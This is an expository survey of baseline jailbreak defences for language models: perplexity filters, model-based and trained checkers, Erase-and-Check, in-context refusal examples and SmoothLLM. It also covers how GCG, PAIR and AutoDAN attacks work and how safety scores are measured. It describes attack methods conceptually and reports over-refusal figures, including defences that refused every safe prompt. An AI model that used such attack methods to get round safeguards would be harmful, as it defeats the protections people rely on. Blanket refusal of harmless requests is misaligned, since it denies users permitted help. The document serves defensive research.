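# Input checks, in-context refusal examples and SmoothLLM as baseline defences against jailbreaks

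## Jailbreaks, the three defences and the three scores

Input checks, in-context refusal examples and SmoothLLM are defences against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a safety-trained language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An input check tests the prompt before the model answers and blocks it if it fails. In-context defence (ICD) places a few examples of refused harmful requests before the user's prompt. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt, takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak succeeded, and returns an answer that agrees with the vote. None of these defences retrains the model, and researchers proposing a newer defence routinely compare it with one or more of them. The comparisons use three kinds of score: how harmful the model's answers to jailbreaks are, how helpful it remains on ordinary requests, and how often a judge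 prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model (the win rate).

### Safety training and how a jailbreak gets round it

Language models learn from internet text, some of it hateful, dangerous or false, and without further training they will reproduce such content for anyone who asks. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *XSTest* that an early version of GPT-4 answered even unsafe prompts helpfully. OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse. Developers mostly do this through feedback. People or other models rate candidate answers, favouring a refusal when the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, for example, and further training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely.

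The refusal is only a learned tendency, though. The model apologises because training has made an apology the likely continuation of such a prompt. A different prompt containing the same request can make a different continuation likely.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's task formally. The attacker starts from a goal G, a plain harmful request that the model would refuse. A judge, written JB, returns 1 if a response is objectionable and 0 if it is not. The attacker searches for a prompt P such that JB(LLM(P)) = 1. Attacks differ mainly in the form they allow P to take.

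In a suffix attack, P is the goal with a machine-optimised string on the end. The standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG repeatedly replaces parts of the string to make a compliant answer more likely. It chooses the replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish. It need not be specific to one request, and in one of the paper's set-ups GCG optimised a single suffix over 25 harmful requests at once. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model has to build the suffix on an open one and hope that it works on the closed one too.

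Fluent jailbreaks contain no odd strings. Some are fixed role-play templates that people share online, and others come from automated search. PAIR uses a second language model to write a jailbreak and refine it over repeated attempts, and it doesn't need access to the target's weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that a successful PAIR jailbreak takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents on average. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts, keeping and recombining the ones that work best.

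Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between GCG and PAIR prompts in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Running a spelling corrector over a GCG prompt changes a large part of the suffix and tends to stop the attack. Running it over a PAIR prompt, such as a story set in a world where fraud is legal, does almost nothing, because the prompt has hardly any spelling mistakes. A summary that drops the fictional frame would help there.

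### Three claims about what a jailbreak is

An input check tries to recognise a jailbreak from the prompt, before the model answers. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is, while a safety classifier tries to detect harmful intent. If jailbreaks can be recognised this way, the model itself doesn't have to become more resistant to them, because the check stops them from reaching it. But a fluent jailbreak reads like ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter misses it, and a classifier has to recognise the harmful request within whatever story surrounds it.

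A model's answer depends on all the text in front of it, so ICD adds refusal examples to outweigh the attacker's text. It adds the same examples to every prompt, including harmless ones, without trying to detect attacks. Röttger and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that added text can have this effect, but also that it has a drawback. When they put a protective system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) in front of Mistral's 7B model, unsafe behaviour fell, but outright refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. They tested instructions rather than examples, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often ICD would make a model refuse safe prompts.

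SmoothLLM relies on jailbreaks being fragile. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix cut its success rate sharply, often by more than a factor of ten, whereas an ordinary question usually survives a few typos. The defence therefore scrambles some characters in each copy of the prompt and takes a vote over the responses. It scrambles the whole prompt because it cannot detect where a suffix begins or whether there is one. The assumption of fragility fits suffix attacks well, but it is much less obvious that it fits fluent attacks such as role-play, which remain readable with typos.

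### Why these methods serve as baselines

The SmoothLLM paper sets four requirements for a defence: it should stop attacks, avoid needless refusals, avoid retraining while using few extra queries, and work with any model, including closed models available only through an API. Simple methods are popular mostly because they meet the last two requirements. Most research groups can't retrain a large model. ICD needs only a few paragraphs of text, and SmoothLLM is a wrapper around the model whose code is public. A perplexity filter needs token probabilities, but it can get them from a small open model instead of the protected one. Some input checks, such as those that read the protected model's internal activations, are less convenient.

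Because the methods are easy to copy, they appear in attack papers as well as defence papers. Robey tests PAIR and GCG against SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 defences on two recent small models, including ICD, SmoothLLM and an input check called Erase-and-Check.

### Attack success rate and harmfulness

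The commonest measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR). For n jailbreak attempts P₁ to Pₙ,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ JB(LLM(Pⱼ)),

which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced a harmful answer. The formula leaves two things open: the attempts and the judge.

The attempts usually start from a public list of harmful requests, which an attack then turns into jailbreaks. AdvBench, the older list, came out with GCG and contains "harmful strings" that the attacker tries to make the model produce and "harmful behaviors" that the model should refuse to help with. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, some original and some drawn from earlier sets including AdvBench. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations.

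ASR depends heavily on the attack. When Mia and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any added defence, it gave harmful help on 2.51% of XSTest's plainly worded unsafe prompts. On 50 AdvBench requests modified by nine different attacks, the average was 34%, with AutoDAN succeeding 76% of the time and GCG never succeeding. A defence that reports 0% against GCG on this model has therefore not improved on the undefended model, so an ASR means little without the undefended model's figure for the same attack.

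Early work often judged answers with a list of refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful jailbreak. Later studies mostly use another language model as the judge. JailbreakBench uses Llama-3-70B and, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), comes with 300 human-labelled examples for calibrating the judge. Judges make mistakes and can classify the same answer differently, which is one reason published comparisons conflict.

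ASR counts each attack as a success or a failure, whereas a harmfulness score grades each answer, often from 1 (a refusal or nothing harmful) to 5 (full and usable help), and researchers report the mean. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) notes that the jailbreaking track of the NeurIPS 2024 competition CLAS used a 1-to-5 scale; other judges use 1 to 10. Grading separates a vague, half-useless answer from a detailed one, but a mean can hide a few very dangerous answers among many refusals, so it is best read alongside the ASR.

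### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Helpfulness is how well the defended model serves ordinary, harmless requests. There is no agreed formula for it. Mia and colleagues have a language model rate each answer for relevancy, response quality and helpfulness, then average the three ratings into one utility score. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 94.92%, 67.88% and 65.20%, for an average of 76.00%. A defence applied to this model should therefore be compared with 76.00% rather than 100%.

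Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Researchers usually measure it with XSTest. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and added 200 unsafe prompts so that a model that answers everything cannot pass. They sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might decline to discuss killing time at an airport and then suggest ways to do it.

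The over-refusal score depends on whether partial refusals count. Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts under its original system prompt and partially refused another 21.6%. Mia and colleagues count both kinds as over-refusal, which would give 59.6%, while a study that counted only full refusals would report 38% for the same answers. JailbreakBench's harmless partners serve the same purpose as XSTest's safe prompts, but some are borderline, and reasonable developers might disagree about refusing them.

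### The win rate

A win rate compares two models' answers. It usually comes from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 mostly simple instructions with an automatic judge. The tested model and a fixed reference model both answer each instruction, and the judge is given the two answers in random order and picks the better one. The win rate is the percentage of instructions on which the judge picks the tested model. Identical answers count as half a win, so the reference model scores 50% against itself.

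The original AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single human rater did (65.7%). Version 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge, and replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a probability of preferring the tested model. The much stronger reference lowered scores. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, fell from 26.5% to 2.6%, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable.

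A later change dealt with length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible and compared it with its own standard answers. Its win rate moved from 22.9% to 64.3% on that instruction alone. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction-difficulty term).

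They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how the judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length. With this correction, the win rate in the same experiment ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction matters for defences because a defence that shortens answers can lower the raw win rate without making the answers worse.

AlpacaEval does not measure safety, as its documentation states. Its everyday instructions are also not designed to detect a defence that refuses harmless prompts because they contain a word like "kill", which XSTest is designed to do.

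### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose we send 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts to an undefended model, the same model with a moderate defence, and a system that refuses everything. The judge rates the harmfulness of each response to a jailbreak from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a successful attack. On the harmless prompts, every real answer scores 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and real answers beat the reference model's three times in four. A refusal scores 1 and always loses.

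| Invented scores | Undefended model | Always refuses | Moderate defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 60% | 0% | 15% |
| Mean harmfulness (1–5) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Over-refusal | 4% | 100% | 12% |
| Mean helpfulness (1–5) | 3.88 | 1.00 | 3.64 |
| Win rate | 72% | 0% | 66% |

A system that never answers anything would rank best on ASR and harmfulness, while a model with no defence would rank best on every other row. The two harm rows can also differ. Suppose the undefended model gave 40 answers rated 5 and 20 rated 3, while the defended one gave 5 and 10. The ASR would fall to a quarter of its old value, but the number of answers rated 5 would fall to an eighth, and only the graded harmfulness score would reflect that larger drop.

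Real defences can behave like the one in the middle column. Two that Mia and colleagues tested, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, had a 0% ASR on XSTest's unsafe prompts but refused all 250 safe ones, for a utility of 0%. They would rank first on XSTest ASR alone, and their overall accuracy was still 44.44% because 200 of the 450 prompts should be refused. Robust Aligned also let through an average of 6.67% of the AdvBench jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refusing every safe prompt is an extreme result and may be partly due to the configuration.

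The win rate needs the most care. A score of 50% marks parity with the reference model, so the moderate defence's 66% is above parity, but the undefended model scored 72%. The defence therefore lowered the win rate by six points, all because of the eight extra refusals. If the same defence were used on a weaker model, or compared against a stronger reference, so that a real answer won only one time in four, the undefended model would score 24% and the defended one 22%. Users would meet the same eight extra refusals, but the measured drop would be two points instead of six.

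## Checking the prompt before the model answers

The best argument for an input check is that a blocked prompt never reaches the model. Operators can also update the check without touching the model, and they save the compute needed to answer blocked prompts. A check can also catch attempts that would have failed anyway. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) argue in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* that malicious users are worth detecting even when they don't immediately succeed.

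"Input check" covers several methods that have little in common. Some measure how odd the text looks. Others ask a language model whether the prompt is harmful, or use a classifier trained on examples. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and tests what is left. A good or bad result for one method is very weak evidence about the others.

### Perplexity filters

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text x with t tokens is

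PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ].

A perplexity of 1,000 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 1,000 equally likely options. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to compute perplexity. They ran GCG against the open chat model Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests and collected 1,407 attack prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some prompts still contained GCG's starting string of 20 exclamation marks and had a perplexity below 18, but nobody had shown that these worked as jailbreaks, so Alon and Kamfonas set them aside. All the other prompts had a perplexity above 200.

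Ordinary prompts were harder to classify. Most of the roughly 175,000 collected had low perplexity, but a few scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper on malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, gives a similar warning about code, web addresses and mathematics. It adds that the filter may need hardly any extra computation, since a model computes these probabilities anyway.

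Alon and Kamfonas chose a threshold using the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and gives recall more weight. The best threshold was 997, and rounding it to 1,000 gave an F2 of 87.2% on the test set. GCG prompts are fairly long, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short, so they then trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length together. It reached an F2 of 94.2%, catching 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. Its F2 score implies only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary test prompts, although most of those prompts came from public datasets and not from real users.

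The threshold of 1,000 applies to perplexity computed with GPT-2. Anyone who uses another model has to find a new threshold, because perplexities from different language models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024).

Because the filter averages over the whole prompt, an attacker could also hide a suffix from it by writing a longer request. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens whose average value of −log p is 3, followed by a 20-token suffix whose average is 8. The average over all 100 tokens is 4, which gives a perplexity of e⁴, or about 55. The suffix alone has a perplexity of e⁸, or about 2,981.

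A windowed filter computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt rather than the whole prompt. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions against attacks optimised for low perplexity as well as for a harmful answer. At the strongest setting that still produced working attacks, almost all of them passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. According to Alon and Kamfonas, the filter also wrongly flagged roughly 7% of AlpacaEval's harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues call perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed".

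More recently, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about each next token. Their detector uses the system prompt to set the normal level and keeps a running total of how far the uncertainty rises above it. The total falls back to zero after an isolated spike but crosses the alarm threshold if the rise is sustained. The method is meant to catch machine-optimised suffixes that are fluent enough to have a normal perplexity overall.

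### Asking a language model whether the prompt is harmful

A more direct check is to ask a language model whether the prompt is harmful. The checker can be a separate model or another copy of the protected one, and it needs no extra training. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested this with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones written by GPT-4. In their input-only setting, the checker sees only the user's prompt. If it answers "harmful", the system refuses. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the protected model.

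The harmful requests with GCG suffixes succeeded against undefended Vicuna-7B 95% of the time. Adding a checker reduced this to 0%, even when the checker was Vicuna itself. A model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, because a suffix that draws out a compliant answer need not change the model's reply to a yes-or-no question about the same text.

There is a less flattering explanation, which is that the checker may simply be reacting to the gibberish. Brown and colleagues also ran the checkers on harmless requests, first alone, then with GCG's untrained starting string, and then with a trained suffix:

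| Harmless requests flagged as harmful | Request alone | With starting string | With trained suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Vicuna flagged almost any prompt followed by a string of exclamation marks, so its perfect record against GCG isn't very impressive. Llama 3 and GPT-4 were not affected by the exclamation marks but still flagged most or all of the harmless requests that carried a trained suffix. Ordinary users don't type such suffixes, so these false alarms matter little in practice, but they make it hard to tell whether the checkers were responding to the requests or only to the suffixes.

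I would also treat the last column with some suspicion.

One paper reports that Microsoft's Azure moderation service flags every harmless request with a trained suffix, but the F1 score it gives elsewhere implies that the service caught only about 3% of the harmful requests with one. Both figures could be right only if the service somehow rated the harmless requests as more harmful than nearly all the harmful ones.

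An attacker who knows about the checker can also attack it. Brown and colleagues optimised a single suffix to fool both the checker and the answering model. With Vicuna in both roles, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary suffix and no checker. With Llama 2 in both roles, the figures were 27% and 45%. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that a checker helps even when it is under attack. But Llama 2's accuracy as a checker was 0%, so it blocked none of the attacks. The success rate fell only because a suffix optimised to fool both models was worse at getting Llama 2 to answer.

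### Trained classifiers

Developers can also train a model specifically to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Llama Guard is Meta's family of such models. Llama Guard 2 is a version of Llama 3 trained further to label a prompt or an answer as "safe" or "unsafe". The system prompt specifies what to look for, but adapting the model to a new kind of attack may also require more training.

Extra training doesn't always make a model a better checker. Brown and colleagues measured an F1 score (which weights recall and precision equally) of about 99 out of 100 for Llama Guard 2 on bare harmful requests. Its score fell to between 94 and 96 when GCG suffixes were attached, while ordinary Llama 3 scored 100 both times. Brown and colleagues suggest that the extra training made Llama Guard 2 worse at handling unnatural-looking text. The comparison may overstate Llama 3's advantage, because the general-purpose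 models readily flagged suffixes on harmless requests.

The best-known classifiers in a deployed system are Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and block, and had language models generate training examples from it. The main concern was help with weapons of mass destruction rather than harmful requests in general. On a set of synthetic jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. These figures are for both classifiers together, so we can't tell from them how well the prompt classifier would work alone.

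### Erase-and-Check

A filter that works on plain requests can still fail when an attacker adds a suffix. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, to recognise harmful prompts. It caught all 120 AdvBench requests held back for testing. They then adapted GCG to attack the classifier, which labelled every harmful prompt safe when 20-token suffixes were added.

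Erase-and-Check is their repair. It takes a filter and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d, and works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt, and block the prompt if the filter flags it.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then delete another and run it again, up to d deletions.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these shortened versions. Otherwise, let the original prompt through.

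Suppose an attacker adds a six-token suffix to a request for bomb-making instructions, and d is 10. After six deletions, the filter checks the original request alone, regardless of what the suffix was or how the attacker found it.

This gives a guarantee. Let P be a harmful prompt and α a suffix of at most d tokens. The proof takes three lines:

1. Deleting |α| tokens from P + α leaves exactly P, and since |α| ≤ d, the procedure always checks this version.
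2. If the filter flags P, the procedure therefore blocks P + α.
3. So Pr[procedure blocks P + α] ≥ Pr[filter flags P], and averaging over any set of harmful prompts preserves the inequality.

The filter's detection rate on bare harmful prompts is thus a lower bound on the procedure's detection rate under attack. Kumar and colleagues call this lower bound the certified accuracy, and measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% when they asked Llama 2 to act as the filter on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, and 100% for DistilBERT on its 120 test requests.

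The guarantee covers only suffixes of up to d tokens added to a request that the filter already recognises as harmful. AdvBench's requests are blunt, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb". If an attacker rewrites such a request as a story, deleting tokens from the end will not recover the blunt version, so the theorem does not cover this attack.

Blocking on a single flag is what makes the guarantee strong. If the procedure instead required most of the shortened versions to look harmful, Kumar and colleagues show that it could not certify suffixes longer than d/2 tokens, because the attacker would control too many of the versions. The drawback is that a harmless prompt now has to pass every check. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would give

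1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 2.1%.

The shortened versions overlap, so real checks are not independent, but the risk still grows with d. Deletion can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a" after a few deletions. To limit this, Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text was short and incomplete, and they included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

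With d set to 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. But these prompts were easy ones written by ChatGPT, including questions about Marie Curie and Halloween folklore. They averaged only about 15 tokens, so most were too short for the procedure to make 20 deletions. Longer prompts, or harmless ones containing alarming words, might well pass less often.

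Running time becomes a serious problem when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. The number of checks grows roughly with n × d for one unbroken block inside a prompt of n tokens, but with nᵈ for scattered tokens. With the fast DistilBERT filter, guarding against two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and guarding against six took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues therefore offer faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and it caught over 94% after nine rounds.

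### Fifteen guardrails on the same data

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences, including most of the kinds of check above. Their main test set had 9,543 harmless and 1,844 malicious prompts from 18 datasets. Because they had trained four of the classifiers on other prompts from those datasets, they added a second test set of 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious prompts from nine datasets that these classifiers had never seen.

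The paper reports recall, precision and accuracy. False-alarm rates are easier to interpret, and they follow from recall, precision and the sizes of the test sets:

| Defence | Attacks caught, main set | False alarms, main set | Attacks caught, unseen datasets | False alarms, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 9.1% | 9.7% | 0.3% | 14.6% |
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | under 0.1% |
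| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Vicuna-13B asked to vet the prompt | 84.7% | 36.3% | 51.9% | 62.5% |
| Vicuna-13B's own refusals | 63.7% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 74.5% | 15.0% | 55.9% | 19.2% |

The perplexity filter flagged harmless prompts more often than malicious ones. This doesn't contradict Alon and Kamfonas, because GCG prompts made up only a small part of the malicious data. Zizzo and colleagues also used a different threshold, the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, with no allowance for odd but harmless text.

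Using Vicuna to check prompts also worked badly. The check, based on a template from Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts in the main set and most of those in the other. Brown and colleagues had found false-alarm rates of 0% to 2% for their checkers, but they tested them on 100 simple requests. A different template or a stronger model might do much better, so this result doesn't rule out the approach.

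DeBERTa, a small classifier, detected attacks better than Llama Guard 2 on both test sets. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public datasets may cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough for a small classifier to learn it, or that larger models may generalise better in ways the public datasets can't show. The second test set contains only 376 malicious prompts, many of them well-known public jailbreaks, so it can't show which explanation is right.

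The accuracy column is the most likely to mislead. A defence that never blocked anything would be 96.5% accurate on the unseen datasets, because 96.5% of those prompts are harmless. Llama Guard 2 caught half of the attacks in those datasets, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.1%. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, also depends on how common attacks are. DeBERTa's precision was 53% on the unseen datasets, where about one prompt in 28 was malicious. If only one prompt in 1,000 were malicious, the same classifier's precision would be about 3%.

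Two rows in the published tables look wrong. Azure's moderation service has identical figures for both test sets, and its 58.5% recall on the main set is inconsistent with its stated accuracy of 98.3%. The combined results imply that its recall on the main set was closer to 20%. OpenAI's moderation service has a combined recall of 84.5%, but it caught only 17.1% of the attacks in one test set and 7.4% in the other. Someone probably swapped the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, in which case the correct figure is 15.5%.

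The checks also differ greatly in size. DeBERTa and similar classifiers need roughly 370 to 550 megabytes of memory, while Vicuna-13B needs 26 gigabytes.

### Wording and behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that they judge a prompt's wording rather than how the model will respond to it. A check can block a prompt that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly, or pass an innocent-looking one that leads to a dangerous answer. Since jailbreaks work by changing how a model responds, the prompt alone may not contain enough information to identify one.

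An operator can update an input check when a new attack appears by adding examples to a classifier's training data or rewriting the instructions given to a checking model. These updates help against attacks the operator knows about, but they give no protection against the first people to use a new one.

The other response is to check the answer too. In Brown and colleagues' output-only setting, the checker reads the model's answer but not the user's prompt. With Vicuna as both the model and the checker, this reduced GCG's success rate from 95% to 0%. An attacker can still target the checker indirectly by telling the model to end its answer with a copy of a second suffix, optimised against the checker. This raised the success rate to 67%. When the checker read the prompt and the answer together, the same attack succeeded only 21% of the time.

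Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces a classifier that reads answers on their own with one that reads each answer in the context of the conversation, because some attacks produce answers that look harmless in isolation. To save compute, a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the conversation-reading classifier on everything.

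## Showing the model examples of refusal

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context defence (ICD), which places examples of refusals before each prompt to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Unlike an input check, ICD lets every prompt through to the model.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

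Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with nothing after it. A capable model will usually supply the right label, although nobody has explained the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt consists of k worked pairs and a new input,

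[x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x],

and the model continues with an answer to x that fits the pattern.

The pairs usually demonstrate one narrow task, such as labelling reviews. ICD uses them to demonstrate a more general behaviour, refusing harmful requests, so the examples can be about a completely different subject from the request that follows.

### How ICD builds the prompt

The procedure has three steps:

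1. Collect a few harmful requests. Wei and colleagues picked theirs at random from AdvBench.
2. Pair each one with a refusal. They got these by putting the plain requests to Vicuna, but an operator could also write them by hand.
3. Place the pairs at the start of the conversation, as if they were earlier exchanges, and put the user's prompt after them.

With two examples, the model receives the following text:

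| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| x₁ | [a harmful request, omitted here] |
| y₁ | "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that. It is illegal and could seriously hurt people." |
| x₂ | [another harmful request, omitted here] |
| y₂ | "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that. It could put someone's life at risk." |
| x | "How do I keep basil alive indoors?" |

Only the last row changes from user to user. The operator doesn't need the model's weights, its token probabilities, or even access to the system prompt, so someone building a product on another company's model can also use ICD.

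### Why a few examples might be enough

Wei and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a harmful distribution and a safe one:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and safety training makes it small but not zero. In this picture, earlier text is evidence about which component is producing the conversation. A refusal is much more likely to come from P_S, so a prompt that already contains refusals shifts the weight towards P_S.

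The separation Δ measures how strong this evidence is. For any harmful request, the theorem assumes that the safe component's preferred refusal is more than e^Δ times as likely under P_S as under P_H. If Δ is 2, that is about 7.4 times. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Each refusal in the prompt multiplies the ratio P_H/P_S by less than e^(−Δ). The requests leave the ratio unchanged, because the theorem assumes that both components give them the same probability.
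2. After k refusals, the ratio is below e^(−kΔ).
3. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. The model's expected harmfulness exceeds that of the safe component alone by at most (2/(1 − λ)) × e^(−kΔ).
4. To keep this excess below a chosen ε, it is enough that

k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

With λ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 2, the bracket is 0.693 + 0.105 + 2.996 = 3.794, and half of that is about 1.9, so two examples are enough. Since ε appears only inside a logarithm, making it ten times smaller raises the number to just four.

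The bound is loose. If we calculate the mixture weights directly, two examples reduce the harmful component's share from 10% to about 0.2%. Even without any examples, a component with a weight of 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to the expected harmfulness, so its contribution was already small.

### Problems with the theory

The formula can't tell an operator how many examples to use, because Wei and colleagues give no way to measure λ or Δ in a real model. The larger problem is the assumption that each component ignores earlier context, so that

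P_S(a | examples, q) = P_S(a | q),

and likewise for P_H. Under this assumption, examples can change the balance between the two components but can't change how either one answers. Real chat models aren't like this. A request such as "now make it shorter" means nothing without the earlier conversation, and in-context learning itself depends on earlier text changing the answer. Two refusals might lead a model to refuse harmful requests, but they might also lead it to start every answer with "I'm sorry". The theory excludes the second possibility by assumption. It also counts each refusal as fresh evidence, although a second apology that is nearly identical to the first may add very little.

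The theorem is also about plain harmful requests, which safety-trained models mostly refuse anyway. It assumes that any given request is equally likely under both components, so no wording can shift the balance between them. In this framework, a jailbreak would have to work by shifting that balance. If a jailbreak prompt were instead 1,000 times as likely under P_H as under P_S, the bracket would grow by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the worked example would need six refusals instead of two. An attacker who can try many prompts will look for one with a much larger ratio.

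Results are mixed even on plain requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on XSTest's unsafe prompts, with and without ICD. With ICD, the share of prompts that the model failed to refuse fell on three models and rose on the other three. The largest fall was on Phi-3.5-Mini, from 31.5% to 26%, and the largest rise was on Mistral-7B, from 28% to 35%. With about 200 prompts, some of the changes are tiny, and Qwen2's rise amounts to roughly one prompt. But Mistral gave about 14 more unsafe answers, and if the theory were right, the share should not have risen on any of the six models.

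### The original experiments

Wei and colleagues tested ICD on AdvBench requests with three open models and GPT-4. They optimised the GCG suffixes on other models and then transferred them to the target. To judge the answers, they combined a list of refusal phrases with a trained classifier, and people settled the disagreements. The attack success rates were:

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
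|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG, no defence | 60% | 21% | 35% | 1% |
| Transferred GCG, Self-Reminder | 39% | 14% | 32% | 0% |
| Transferred GCG, one ICD example | 12% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Transferred GCG, two ICD examples | 4% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defence | 59% | 26% | 43% | 20% |
| PAIR, Self-Reminder | 50% | 25% | 34% | 16% |
| PAIR, one ICD example | 51% | 16% | 14% | 8% |
| PAIR, two ICD examples | 48% | 2% | 12% | 2% |

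The effect of ICD seems to depend on the particular pairing of model and attack. On Vicuna, two examples nearly eliminated transferred GCG, which uses gibberish suffixes, but reduced the success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent jailbreaks, only from 59% to 48%. This pattern didn't hold on the other models. Two examples cut PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 from 26% to 2%, while transferred GCG still succeeded 21% of the time on Qwen.

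The refusal examples also came from the same list as the test requests, so the examples may have suited those requests better than they would requests from elsewhere.

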